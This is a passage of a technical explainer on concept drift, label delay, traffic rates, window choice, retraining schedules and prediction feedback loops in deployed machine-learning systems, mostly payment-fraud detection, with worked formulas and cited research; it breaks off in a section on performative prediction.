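# Concept drift, feedback loops and changing data rates in deployed machine-learning systems

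## What changes when a trained model meets live data

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rules from examples. In supervised learning, each example pairs inputs with a known outcome, called the label, and training adjusts the model until it can predict the label from the inputs. Developers usually train a model on a fixed set of past examples, test it on examples they held back, and then use it on new cases. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) states the assumption behind this routine, which is that one unchanging process generates the data during training, testing and use. This assumption often fails once the model is in use. New cases can differ from old ones, they can arrive faster or slower than planned, and the model's own decisions can change the data it later receives.

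Payment-card fraud shows these problems together. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system modelled on the one their industrial partner runs. When a customer asks to pay online, security checks must answer within a few milliseconds, and then hand-written rules block the obvious frauds. A trained classifier scores every payment that gets through, using details such as the amount, the merchant and the cardholder's past habits. Investigators phone cardholders about the most suspicious payments and record the answers. Each remaining payment has no label until the cardholder disputes the charge or enough time passes, perhaps a month, for the company to assume the payment was genuine. At the end of each day, the company retrains the classifier on the labels it has. Frauds make up about 0.2% of the payments in the researchers' data. *How we built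 it*, an engineering account from the online payments company Stripe, puts the figure at about 0.1%.

### How the data drift

Let X stand for the inputs (everything the system knows about a payment) and Y for the label, fraud or genuine. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of the two. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, call this distribution the concept. In their definition concept drift occurs between times t and u whenever P_t(X,Y) differs from P_u(X,Y). That is the broad sense of the term. The kinds of drift come from splitting the joint distribution in two ways:

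P(X,Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

Here P(Y | X) is the chance that a payment with given details is fraudulent, P(X) is the mix of details across all payments, P(X | Y) is the mix of details among fraudulent payments and among genuine ones, and P(Y) is the share of payments that are fraudulent.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) without a change in P(Y | X). During the holidays people buy more and different things, but a large order from a foreign electronics shop may be as risky as it was in June. The relationship the model learned still holds, but the model may have learned it poorly for purchases that were rare in the training data and are now common.

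Concept drift in the narrow sense is a change in P(Y | X). Suppose fraudsters who used to order televisions switch to small gift cards. A small gift-card order used to be almost always genuine, but the same order is now risky, so the model's rule has become wrong.

With label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) does not. For example, fraud might triple after a criminal group puts a batch of stolen card numbers on sale, though each fraud looks like those of last month. Label shift usually changes P(Y | X) too, so the model's probabilities become outdated even if it already recognises the pattern. Suppose a combination of details is 50 times as common among frauds as among genuine payments. By Bayes' rule, a payment with those details has a 9% chance of being fraud when 0.2% of all payments are fraudulent, and a 23% chance when 0.6% are.

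A change in the share of frauds can also change a model's measured precision, the share of its alarms that are real frauds, even if the model is no better or worse. Suppose a model catches 80% of frauds (its recall) and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of genuine payments. If fraud triples from 0.2% to 0.6% of payments, precision rises from 62% to 83%. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, therefore track recall and specificity (the share of genuine cases correctly identified), which do not depend on the share of frauds in this way. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, report that the precision of eBay's production fraud score, weighted by money and set to catch 80% of fraud, fell from 61% in April 2026 to 19% in May. They attribute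 the fall to a shifting mix of fraud, but the two figures alone cannot show whether the model got worse or fraud became harder to detect that month.

Drift terminology is inconsistent. *CaDrift* (2026) calls a change in P(Y | X) "real" drift and uses "virtual" drift as another name for covariate shift. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), virtual drift is any change in P(X), whether or not P(Y | X) also changes. Webb and colleagues list "prior probability shift" among the common names for a change in P(Y | X), while Prati and de Faria use "prior shift" for a change in P(Y). Žliobaitė (2010) dropped the real/virtual distinction in *Learning under Concept Drift*, arguing that P(Y | X) depends on P(X | Y) anyway. The distinction still matters for detection, because a change in the inputs is visible at once, whereas a change only in P(Y | X)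 stays hidden until the labels arrive.

Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. In sudden drift, one distribution abruptly replaces another, as when a gang starts using a new technique overnight. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist for a while, and more and more cases come from the new one. Žliobaitė points out that the first few new cases are easy to mistake for noise. In incremental drift, a single pattern changes in small steps, as when the typical fraudulent amount rises by a euro a week. In recurring drift, an old pattern returns, as when a scam disappears and later comes back.

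Webb and colleagues quantify these shapes using a distance D between two distributions. The magnitude of a drift, D(t,u), is the distance between the distributions at its start, t, and its end, u. Its path length is the sum of all the small movements in between, and its average rate is the path length divided by the elapsed time. If a fraud scheme appears in March and vanishes in May, the magnitude from February to June may be close to zero while the path length is considerable. The rate is one way to express drift speed, v, which is how far the quantity being learned moves per unit of time. Because the choice of D is left open, values of v are not comparable between systems that measure distance differently.

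Researchers disagree about whether predictable seasonal change counts as concept drift. It does under the definition of Webb and colleagues, because the December distribution differs from the July one. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the change of seasons as an example of recurring drift, and *The Window Dilemma* gives the difference between weekday and weekend use of public transport. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, reserve the word for unforeseeable change, so they treat hot summers and cool winters as part of the concept. Žliobaitė's earlier overview counted seasonal change as drift if its timing was uncertain. For example, ice-cream sales peak every summer, but nobody knows in which week the peak will begin.

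For someone running a model, it is more useful to know whether the training data cover a seasonal cycle than whether the cycle is predictable. In Manapat's talk on fraud detection at Stripe, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, the example model is trained on payments from January to September, validated on October's and deployed on 31 December. The Christmas rush is predictable, but the training data contain no examples of one for the model to learn from before its first.

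The term "concept drift" dates from 1986, when Schlimmer and Granger described the problem of learning step by step from noisy data and presented STAGGER, a program that adapted as the concept changed. In the 1990s, Widmer and Kubat's FLORA programs trained on a sliding window of recent examples, an idea still widely used. Žliobaitė identifies waves of interest around 1998, around 2004 and from 2007, and attributes the third to growing volumes of streaming data and greater computing power. Meanwhile, statisticians studied the related problem of dataset shift, which also covers differences between the places or settings where people use a model, such as two hospitals or two cities. By 2022, Read and Žliobaitė could find around 20,000 papers from the previous five years with classification and data streams in the title. They complained that many tested their methods only on synthetic data or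 on small, decades-old datasets replayed as streams.

### Four clocks

How much harm drift does depends on timing, and a deployed system has to keep up with several rates at once.

The arrival rate, λ, is the number of new cases, labels or requests that reach the system per unit of time. One experiment by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues covers more than 54 million payments over ten months, or roughly 180,000 a day. At their fraud rate of 0.2%, about 360 of those would be fraudulent. The arrival rate also varies. *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports Stripe figures showing that purchases through AI shopping agents, programs that buy on a person's behalf, rose 71% from one Friday to the next in November 2026. A third of the people using such agents on the second Friday were first-time users. A day like that can raise λ and change the mix of payments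 at the same time.

In card fraud detection, the speed of drift depends on how quickly shoppers and criminals change their behavior. It is also the hardest of these rates to measure, because nobody directly observes P(X,Y), the joint distribution of inputs and labels. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) notes that fraud teams mostly notice drift when errors go up, and instead measures the shift in inputs across Belgian card payments from March to May 2015.

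Label delay, L, is the time between a prediction and the moment its true outcome is known. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports measurements from a working system in which the company blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. Disputes by cardholders can take longer, and Manapat describes allowing 60 days for them to arrive. In consumer credit, where the outcome is whether a borrower repays, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay at 12 to 36 months. A monitor, which is a procedure that watches a deployed model and raises an alarm, has to wait out this delay if it works from the model's errors.

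How fast the system answers and retrains also matters. A useful measure is the load ratio, ρ, which is the work that arrives divided by the work the system can do in the same time. If investigators can check 100 cards a day and the classifier flags 120, ρ is 1.2, and either the queue grows by 20 cards a day or someone drops the excess. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues model a system that drops the excess, passing on only as many top-ranked cases as the staff can handle.

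Developers often train on a window, w, of recent data, whose length they can fix in days or in cases. At 180,000 payments a day, a window of 5.4 million cases covers 30 days; if traffic doubles, it covers 15. The shorter period may help or hurt the model, depending on how fast fraud is changing. The training data also ages both before launch and while the model is in use. In Manapat's example, the newest payment in the training set is three months old when the model launches and fifteen months old when the next model arrives a year later.

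Ordinary training and testing hide these problems. The program reads each row of a stored dataset only when it is ready, so being slow doesn't lower a model's score. The labels are available immediately. If the developers split the rows at random, the training and test sets both include data from every month, and the results mostly don't show drift between months. Researchers who work on data streams often use test-then-train evaluation instead, in which the model predicts each case in order and only then learns from it. This preserves the order of events but can still overstate the model's performance. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues object that most fraud studies assume the true label of every payment arrives regularly, for example daily, which doesn't happen at any real card company.

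Some deployed models do not need constant updating. Read and Žliobaitė argue that a model trained once can perform well on a data stream for a long time if drift is rare, small or very slow, and that researchers too often assume models must update instantly and use very little memory.

### When the model shapes its own data

The classifier that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe only raises alerts. At eBay and Stripe the model also blocks payments, and no one ever learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. Qu and colleagues' training data for February 2026 combine 2.06 million labelled approved payments with 3.91 million blocked payments that will never have labels. Blocking creates a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs change the data on which it is later used, judged or retrained. Alerts alone create a milder loop, because the most recent labels come from the payments that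 the classifier ranked as most suspicious.

Manapat reports that when Stripe retrained its model after a year of blocking, the new model was clearly worse, first in validation and then in production, even though it used the same features and algorithm. He attributed the decline to the old model having removed the clearest frauds from the new model's training data. Fraudsters also adapt, and *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) treats the resulting drift as adversarial, but Manapat thought adaptation could not explain such a steep drop. This is one engineer's account of one company, though the mechanism is easy to follow and the eBay figures show how much data blocking can remove.

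Manapat describes a remedy in which the company deliberately lets a few suspicious payments through. Suppose 100,000 of a million payments score above the blocking threshold, and the company lets a random 5% of them proceed. If 4,000 of those 5,000 prove fraudulent, each represents twenty frauds above the threshold, or about 80,000 in total. Another 10,000 known frauds scored below the threshold, so the model is catching about 80,000 out of 90,000, a recall of 0.89. The payments let through are given the same weight of twenty when the model is retrained. Because the company pays for the fraud it lets in, Manapat prefers to admit more payments near the threshold, where the model is unsure, and almost none with the highest scores.

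Feedback strength, b, measures how much the recorded outcome changes when the deployed prediction rises by one unit. If raising the predicted fraud rate for a group of payments by one percentage point causes enough extra blocking to lower recorded fraud by half a point, b is −0.5. Performative prediction theory studies predictions that change the distribution of what they predict. One of its central ideas is the stable point, a model that stays the same when retrained on the data it produces. Such a model can still be inaccurate. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) describes lenders' models that persistently reject certain groups of applicants, who then never enter the training data. A mistaken rejection can persist through any number of retrainings because no new example contradicts it.

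Drift, overload and feedback do different kinds of damage. The most familiar kind is lower accuracy, where the system still produces answers but more of them are wrong. A system fails outright when it doesn't produce a usable answer in time. A payment check that takes a minute is useless at an online checkout, however accurate it is, and an accuracy figure computed only from completed checks will not show this failure.

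Instability appears across successive versions of the model. If one version blocks every order in which the card and the internet address come from different countries, those orders never receive labels. The next training set therefore contains few frauds of that type, and the next version lets the orders through. New frauds then enter the data, and the following version blocks the orders again. Versions can also keep moving in one direction. If the company fills in the missing labels by recording every blocked payment as a fraud, each retraining uses more supposed frauds near the threshold and the model blocks a little more, until it refuses large numbers of good customers.

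## Theory: how arrival rates limit learning from changing data

A model can get worse when data arrives more slowly, even if every new case looks ordinary. For example, an online shop may take far fewer orders in January than in December, though the products, amounts and addresses are all familiar and there is spare computing capacity. A fraud model that learns from recent orders then has fewer of them per hour, so it must either use a smaller sample or include older orders that are more out of date. The slowdown can also make the model's predicted probabilities wrong if legitimate orders fall more than fraudulent ones, and it changes every input that counts events per hour.

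### Estimating a moving average

The loss of accuracy from having fewer cases is easiest to calculate for a model that is a single number. Suppose the shop estimates its current average order value by averaging all orders from the last w hours. Orders arrive evenly at λ per hour. Their values vary independently around the true average with standard deviation σ, and the true average rises by v per hour.

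The window holds λw orders. An average of n independent values typically misses the true average by σ/√n, so the sampling error is σ/√(λw). The orders in the window are also w/2 hours old on average, and the true average has risen by vw/2 since then. This is the lag error. A longer window lowers the sampling error and raises the lag error, and their sum is

E(w) = σ/√(λw) + vw/2

The sum is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when w^(3/2) = σ/(v√λ). The best window and the least total error are therefore

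w* = (σ²/(v²λ))^(1/3)

E* = 1.5(σ²v/λ)^(1/3)

Adding the two errors is a convention. Statisticians more often add their squares, which makes the best window 26% longer and the calculated error lower, but keeps the cube roots. For a given σ, the least error depends only on the ratio v/λ, so an eightfold fall in traffic doubles the error, as does an eightfold rise in drift speed.

With σ = 1, v = 0.01 per hour and λ = 100 per hour, the best window is 4.6 hours, which holds 464 orders, and the total error is about 0.070. If one unit is €50, the shop's estimate of its average order value is off by about €3.50.

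If traffic falls to 12.5 orders an hour, the best window doubles to 9.3 hours and the error doubles to about 0.14. If the shop keeps its 4.6-hour window, it averages only 58 orders, but the error is only slightly worse, at about 0.15. If it instead keeps a window of 464 orders, the window covers 37 hours and the error is about 0.23. This failure is easy to miss because the sample is as large as before, so a margin of error calculated from the sample size looks just as good even though the lag error has grown eightfold.

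If traffic rises to 800 an hour instead, all three windows do better than before, provided the system can process the extra orders.

| Orders per hour | Retuned window | Window fixed at 4.6 hours | Window fixed at 464 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 0.139 (9.3 hours, 116 orders) | 0.154 (58 orders) | 0.232 (37 hours) |
| 100 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 800 | 0.035 (2.3 hours, 1,857 orders) | 0.040 (3,713 orders) | 0.049 (35 minutes) |

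In this model, a window fixed in hours is never worse than one fixed in cases, if both were the best size for the original arrival rate. This result assumes that drift depends on elapsed time, but sometimes the cases themselves cause it. A cutting tool wears a little with each part it cuts, and a fraud gang may change its method after every hundred attempts, however long those take. If the average moves by a fixed amount δ per case, the best window is (σ²/δ²)^(1/3) cases at any arrival rate, so a window fixed in hours becomes the wrong size when the rate changes. It therefore helps to consider what makes the data change before choosing how to fix a window.

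The calculation also assumes that arrivals are even. *An Algorithm-Centered Approach To Model Streaming Data* (2024) instead treats each case's arrival time as a random variable. The cases in a time window are then a sample from a mixture of the distributions at different times, with more weight on busy times. This weighting matters just after traffic changes. Two hours after the fall from 100 orders an hour to 12.5, a 4.6-hour window holds 25 orders placed since the fall and 264 placed before it. The average age of all the orders in the window is 3.1 hours, compared with 2.3 when arrivals are even, so the lag error is temporarily about a third larger.

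The value of a higher arrival rate also depends on whether the observations are independent. If traffic rises eightfold because eight times as many people are shopping, the sample is eight times as informative. If instead the same customers each send eight near-identical requests, the sampling error hardly changes, and shortening the window because λ has risen would discard useful data.

Label delay, L, makes everything in the window older. If the newest usable label is L hours old, the lag error becomes

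v(L + w/2)

The extra term, vL, doesn't depend on the window, so w* stays the same and the minimum error rises by vL. With v = 0.01 and labels that take a day, the error in the example rises from 0.070 to 0.31, and more traffic can't bring it below 0.24. A system with slow labels therefore gains more from faster labels than from more cases. Suppose 1% of the labels arrive after a day and the rest after 30 days. Using only the one-day labels gives an error of about 0.56, while waiting for all the labels gives about 7.3. Real fresh labels may be less useful than this, because the model's output often determines which cases investigators check first.

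### When honest traffic falls and fraud does not

The total arrival rate can hide different rates for different classes. Suppose a payment company receives 9,900 honest payments and 100 fraudulent ones an hour, so 1% of payments are fraudulent. During a holiday, honest payments fall to 1,900 an hour while fraudulent ones stay at 100, so fraud now makes up 5% of payments. Payments within each class look the same as before, so this is label shift, caused entirely by the drop in the arrival rate of honest payments.

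The effect on the model's scores follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest to apply to odds. A payment that the model scores at 20% has odds of fraud of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. That score reflects the old ratio of fraudulent to honest payments, 1 to 99. The new ratio, 1 to 19, is 99/19, or about 5.2, times as high, so the odds should be multiplied by the same factor. This gives odds of about 1.30, or a probability of about 57%.

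If the company blocks payments that are more likely fraudulent than not, it should now block every payment the model scores above 16%. Without correcting the scores, it will still block only those above 50%. If honest payments instead triple to 29,700 an hour in a busy season and fraud stays at 100, a score of 20% should become about 8%, and one of 50% should become 25%. Without that correction, the company will block many customers it should let through.

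The correction is simple arithmetic once the new class rates are known, but they are hard to learn in time. The company can immediately see that payments have fallen from 10,000 to 2,000 an hour. It can't tell from this count whether fraud stayed at 100 an hour or also fell by four fifths, to 20. If fraud also fell, the old scores are still right. To distinguish the two cases, the company needs either labels, which arrive late, or an estimate based on how the scores have shifted, which assumes that each class still looks the same.

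Retraining eventually fixes the scores, but how soon depends on the training window. A window of 100,000 payments covers ten hours at the original traffic and 50 hours at holiday traffic, so its data mix the old and new fraud rates for the first 50 hours of the holiday. A ten-hour window contains only holiday payments after the first ten hours.

### Inputs that count events

Fraud models often use counts as inputs, such as the number of payments at a merchant in the past hour, because an unusual burst can reveal someone testing stolen cards. Whether a count is unusual depends on traffic. Suppose a merchant normally averages 20 payments an hour, arriving at random, and the model has learned to treat more than 40 as suspicious. Random variation almost never takes the count that high. If traffic doubles for a day, to an average of 40 payments an hour, about 46% of hours exceed the limit without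 any attack.

When traffic falls, attacks become harder to detect. An attack that adds 30 payments an hour used to raise the count to about 50. If normal traffic drops to five an hour, the same attack raises the count to only 35, and the model doesn't flag it. No single payment looks odd in either situation. Both the distribution of the inputs and P(Y | X), the chance of fraud given the inputs, have changed, because 45 payments an hour used to indicate an attack and on the busy day usually doesn't.

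One remedy is to divide the count by the number expected for that hour, or by total traffic, so that the input measures excess rather than volume. This corrects for the change in scale, but the ratio is still noisier when counts are low. Random variation is about 22% of the average for a count that averages 20, and about 45% for one that averages five. Twice the expected traffic at a merchant is therefore much weaker evidence of an attack in a quiet hour than in a busy one, and a model can't distinguish the two cases if its only input is the ratio.

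### What the learning bounds guarantee

Theorists have found the same trade-off for whole classes of models more complicated than an average. Their results usually measure drift per case. If drift depends on elapsed time, with rate v, and cases arrive at rate λ, the drift per case is Δ = v/λ, so slower arrivals mean more drift per case. The results also depend on the VC dimension, d, which measures how flexible a class of yes/no rules is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For rules that divide a plane with a straight line, d is three.

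Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements*, studied a rule that changes gradually while the mix of inputs stays fixed. The drift per case, Δ, is the probability that the old and new rules disagree about a random case. For two common classes, rules with a flat boundary and rules that require each input to lie within a range, they proved that no algorithm, even with unlimited computing power, can keep its error rate below ε if Δ exceeds a constant times ε²/d. According to Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, Long later found a method that tolerates drift of this order for any class with a finite d, though it is typically too slow to run. The achievable error rate is therefore roughly √(dΔ).

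This setting makes learning easier by assuming that some rule in the class labels every case correctly. In *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, Barve and Long dropped that assumption and let the whole joint distribution of inputs and labels drift. They aimed for an error rate at most ε above that of the best rule in the class. The drift per case, Δ, can then be at most about ε³/d, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the achievable excess error is roughly (dΔ)^(1/3).

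The exponents differ because sampling error shrinks more slowly when labels are noisy. With m perfectly labelled cases, it falls roughly as d/m, and balancing this against a drift error of mΔ gives √(dΔ). With noisy labels it falls only as √(d/m), which gives the cube root of dΔ. For the noisy setting, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012) derived a best window proportional to (d/Δ²)^(1/3) cases in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*. This is the moving-average formula with d in place of σ². To halve the error at the same hourly drift, a system needs about four times the traffic with clean labels and eight times with noisy ones.

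All of this assumes a known limit on the drift per case. Hanneke and colleagues removed that assumption for the noise-free setting, and let the drift Δ_t differ at every step. Their algorithm looks for the longest recent stretch of data that some rule in the class fits with only about d mistakes, ignoring logarithmic factors, and uses that rule for the next prediction. With high probability, its error at time T is at most a constant times

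min over m of [ (1/m) Σ_i Σ_j Δ_j + (d log(m/d) + log(1/δ))/m ]

Here i runs over the last m cases, j runs over the steps from each of those cases to the present, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The double sum adds up how far the rule has moved since each case arrived, so it generalizes the lag error. The algorithm does nearly as well as it would if it were given the drift in advance.

These guarantees are strong because they hold for any sequence of changes within the assumptions, but the assumptions exclude much of what happens in deployed systems. The cases must be independent, and each true label must arrive before the next prediction. Hanneke and colleagues also need a fixed input distribution and error-free labels. The lower bounds show only that some drifting sequence defeats every algorithm, and a typical sequence may be easier. The constants are also large (one in the proof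 by Hanneke and colleagues is at least 145), so the bounds are useful for predicting how error changes with traffic but much less useful for predicting the error itself.

The measure of drift can also be too pessimistic. Barve and Long used total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. This can be large even when the change doesn't affect the model's performance. Mohri and Muñoz Medina replaced it with discrepancy, the largest change in expected loss for any rule in the class. If customers switch from shoes to hats and every candidate rule is wrong as often on hats as on shoes, the discrepancy is zero. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found a real example in a public card-fraud dataset. Between the earlier and later halves of the data, 190 of 428 inputs had clearly shifted, but the model did not get consistently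 worse.

### Where steady drift misleads

A constant speed v describes many changes poorly. Suppose the shop's average order value jumps by 1 every 100 hours and stays constant in between. The average speed is 0.01 per hour, as before, and a 4.6-hour window again has an average error of 0.070. But the lag error now starts at about 1 after each jump, falls to zero within about five hours and stays there for the other 95. A system that knew when each jump occurred could use all the data since the latest one and nothing older, and its average error would be about 0.02. With sudden drift, the main difficulty is finding the jump, which a fixed window cannot do.

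After a sudden change, traffic determines how quickly the system recovers. *DriftSurf* (2020), a method for sudden drift that includes the arrival rate, defines recovery time as the time an algorithm needs to reach a model based only on data from after the change. In the shop example, a system that restarts with only new data after a jump needs σ²/(λε²) hours to reduce the sampling error to ε. For an error of 0.1, this is one hour at 100 orders an hour and eight hours at 12.5. If the system instead keeps a 464-order window and never detects the jump, old orders remain in the window for 4.6 hours at the higher rate and 37 at the lower.

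Recurring drift causes the opposite problem, because old data become useful again. On Monday morning, a 4.6-hour window is full of orders from Sunday night, but orders from earlier Monday mornings would be a better guide. A small back-and-forth movement can also make v look high when forgetting has no benefit. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Huang and Wang, 2023) gives the example of an average that rises slightly in one period and falls by the same amount in the next. Its path length is considerable, but the movements cancel out, so the learner can treat the entire history as stable.

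During gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist, so the average may be the wrong thing to learn. Suppose an old group of customers spends €20 per order and a new group spends €100. Halfway through the change, the average order is correctly measured as €60, but neither group spends that amount. Read (2018) points out in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* that resetting a model whenever drift appears removes outdated information but leaves a noisier model trained on less data. During a long period of drift, repeated resets lead developers to add more and more models to average out the noise.

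A shorter window is not always the right response to faster drift, because parts of a model can drift at different speeds. In *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error* (2018), Zaidi, Webb and colleagues ran three related classifiers on artificial streams of 5,000 cases, with windows of 20, 50 and 500 cases. The simplest was naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent within each class, and the other two allowed for progressively more interaction between inputs. The results mostly followed the theory. Naive Bayes did best with the 20-case window under fast drift and the 50-case window under medium drift. But under fast drift the two more complex classifiers did better with longer windows. They couldn't estimate the drifting relationships at any window length, so they gained more from measuring the few that stayed constant.

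### Choosing a window from the data

The formula for w* requires v, which nobody observes, so a practical method has to choose the window from the data. The algorithm in Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, starts with a window containing only the latest case. At each step, it compares the most recent r cases with the most recent 2r. If they differ by no more than sampling noise could explain, it doubles the window, and otherwise it stops at r. Mazzetto and Upfal proved that, with high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best bound any window could give, although the algorithm never estimates the drift.

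This approach also adjusts to traffic without measuring time. When arrivals slow down, the same number of cases covers more time, so the older half of the window differs more from the newer half and the doubling tends to stop sooner. The algorithm's window therefore tends to shrink, as the best window does in the moving-average example, where it falls from 464 orders to 116 when traffic drops. However, the guarantee is loose because the bound in the proof multiplies the sampling error by 21.

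Huang and Wang group the data into periods of B cases. They fit one model on a long window and another on a shorter, more recent one, and compare the two on the recent data. If the long-window model isn't clearly worse, they keep the longer window, which they summarise as "expansion until proven guilty". When σ = 1, an average over k periods has a sampling error of 1/√(Bk), and drift below roughly that size is harmless. Quadrupling the number of cases per period therefore halves the amount of drift that is harmless. They tested the method on nurse staffing, using visits to New York City emergency departments. Indiscriminately including data from more than six months earlier cost twice as much as using only the previous week's. Their method cut costs by 3% to 64%, depending on the alternative it was compared with.

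"Clearly worse" needs a threshold. In *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, Li, Lyu and Wang (2026) set it by repeatedly resampling the recent data and measuring how much the fit varies by chance. When observations depend on their neighbours, as market returns do, they resample whole blocks. They proved, for the simple case of an average that jumps once, that with enough data the method almost certainly rejects a window reaching back past a large enough jump. It can miss a small one. In their tests on market data, fixed windows reacted much later than the adaptive method to the 2008 financial crisis and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but the adaptive method did not perform best in every simulation.

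*Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) extends the idea to conformal prediction, which gives each forecast a range that contains the outcome with a chosen probability. Here the best window is of order T^(2β/(2β+1)), where T is the number of observations and β describes how smoothly the distribution changes. For β = 1 the exponent is 2/3, the same as for the moving average if the drift per observation is proportional to 1/T. The paper proves that trying a limited set of windows on held-out data works about as well as knowing the best one beforehand.

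The best window also depends on the model. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) divide a bound on the error into three parts: how badly the best model in the class fits, the sampling error, and the drift. The sampling term depends on the number of cases in the window and the drift term on how far the distribution has moved during that window, so a change in traffic affects them differently. They also proved that no method can avoid a drift term of this order in the worst case.

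In the worked example, one case arrives per period, and the relationship to be learned is a straight line, whose slope moves by η per period, plus a small curve of size γ. A linear model cannot fit the curve but needs only about η^(−1/2) periods of data. A more flexible model can learn the curve but needs about η^(−3/5) periods. The flexible model is better when η is small compared with γ⁵, and the linear model when η is much larger. If B cases arrive per period, the same calculation applies with η/B in place of η. A company that loses most of its traffic may therefore need a simpler model as well as a different data window, even if the relationship is changing no faster than before.

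Capponi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the returns of 17 US industries from 1990 to 2016. In each of the three recessions, a linear model trained on the latest 64 months predicted returns in more than half of the industries better than a random forest, a more flexible model, trained on the full history. Choosing the model and window together explained 4.9% of the variation in returns, 14% more than the best fixed window. The absolute gain is small, as is usual in forecasting markets.

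### When to retrain

So far the model has been up to date at every moment. In practice a team retrains it at intervals, and in between it falls behind. If the interval is R hours and the quantity moves by v per hour, the model is R/2 hours out of date on average, which adds vR/2 to the error. Suppose each retraining costs c and one unit of error costs e per prediction. With λ predictions an hour, the hourly cost is c/R + eλvR/2, which is lowest when

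R* = √(2c/(eλv))

With c = €50, e = €1, v = 0.01 and λ = 100 predictions an hour, the team should retrain every ten hours. At 12.5 predictions an hour the interval becomes 28 hours, and at 800 it becomes 3.5 hours. More traffic justifies more frequent retraining even if the drift hasn't changed, because every hour of staleness affects more decisions.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, study a more general version that doesn't assume steady drift. They combine the costs into a ratio, α = c/(eN), where N is the number of predictions per period, and prove that over T periods the best schedule has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. L here is the largest difference in error that one extra period of fresh data can make, not the label delay. If the limit is below one, retraining isn't worthwhile.

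Suppose retraining costs €20,000, a mistake costs €1, and a model one month fresher has an error rate at most 0.01 percentage points lower. With a million predictions a month, α is 0.02 and the limit on the number of retrainings in a year is negative, so the team should not retrain. With eight million, the limit rises to seven, but this is a loose limit. If the error rate does rise by 0.01 points every month, retraining once, in the middle of the year, is cheapest. Regol and colleagues therefore also forecast how current and future models will perform, and base the decision to retrain on how uncertain those forecasts are. Their method beat the existing ones on seven datasets, two of them artificial.

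Neither calculation includes the time that retraining takes. Dasari included it in 3,933 simulated runs, in which the number of retrainings was limited and the old model stayed in use until its replacement was ready. For models that don't change between retrainings, Dasari compared a regular schedule with two reactive methods, one that retrained when errors rose and one that used a statistical drift detector. The regular schedule was more accurate by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points on artificial data with sudden or gradual drift. The first reactive method often used up its retrainings on random noise before the drift began, and the second missed gradual changes. The reactive methods did better than the schedule only with recurring drift. When the model also learned a little from every case, the choice of when to retrain made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons, but that result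 applies to a linear model whose labels arrive immediately.

Dasari measures time in cases, so the length of a retraining job depends on traffic. A job that takes four hours spans 400 cases at 100 an hour and 3,200 at 800 an hour. With 20 retrainings planned over 10,000 cases, one is due every 500. If each takes 520 cases, the next falls due while the previous one is still running, and the system completes only about half of those planned. A schedule set in cases can therefore work in normal traffic but miss many retrainings in a surge, when R* is shortest.

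Delayed labels make the decision to retrain even harder, because the team has to judge the current model on old results. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) trains a program to make each decision from the readings available at the time. In its tests with delayed labels, a cautious version of the program outperformed common rules of thumb, including a fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings. The timing of the retrainings therefore mattered as well as their number.

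## Theory: retraining on data the model has influenced

In the calculations so far, the data changed for reasons outside the model, and retraining on recent cases brought the model up to date. If the model's predictions change the data, retraining also changes what the next model has to learn. Suppose a video platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and puts the videos with the highest predictions at the top. People watch these videos for longer partly because of where they appear, and the next model learns from the inflated watch times.

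Such loops can help bring about the predicted outcome or prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the return. Feedback strength, b, is positive in the first example and negative in the second.

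### From the deployed model to the data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes these loops in a general mathematical form. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The paper replaces a single fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when an organisation uses the model with parameters θ.

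*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the loop as two repeating steps: developers fit a model, and deploying it shifts the data. In symbols, repeated retraining is

θ_{t+1} = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ_t)

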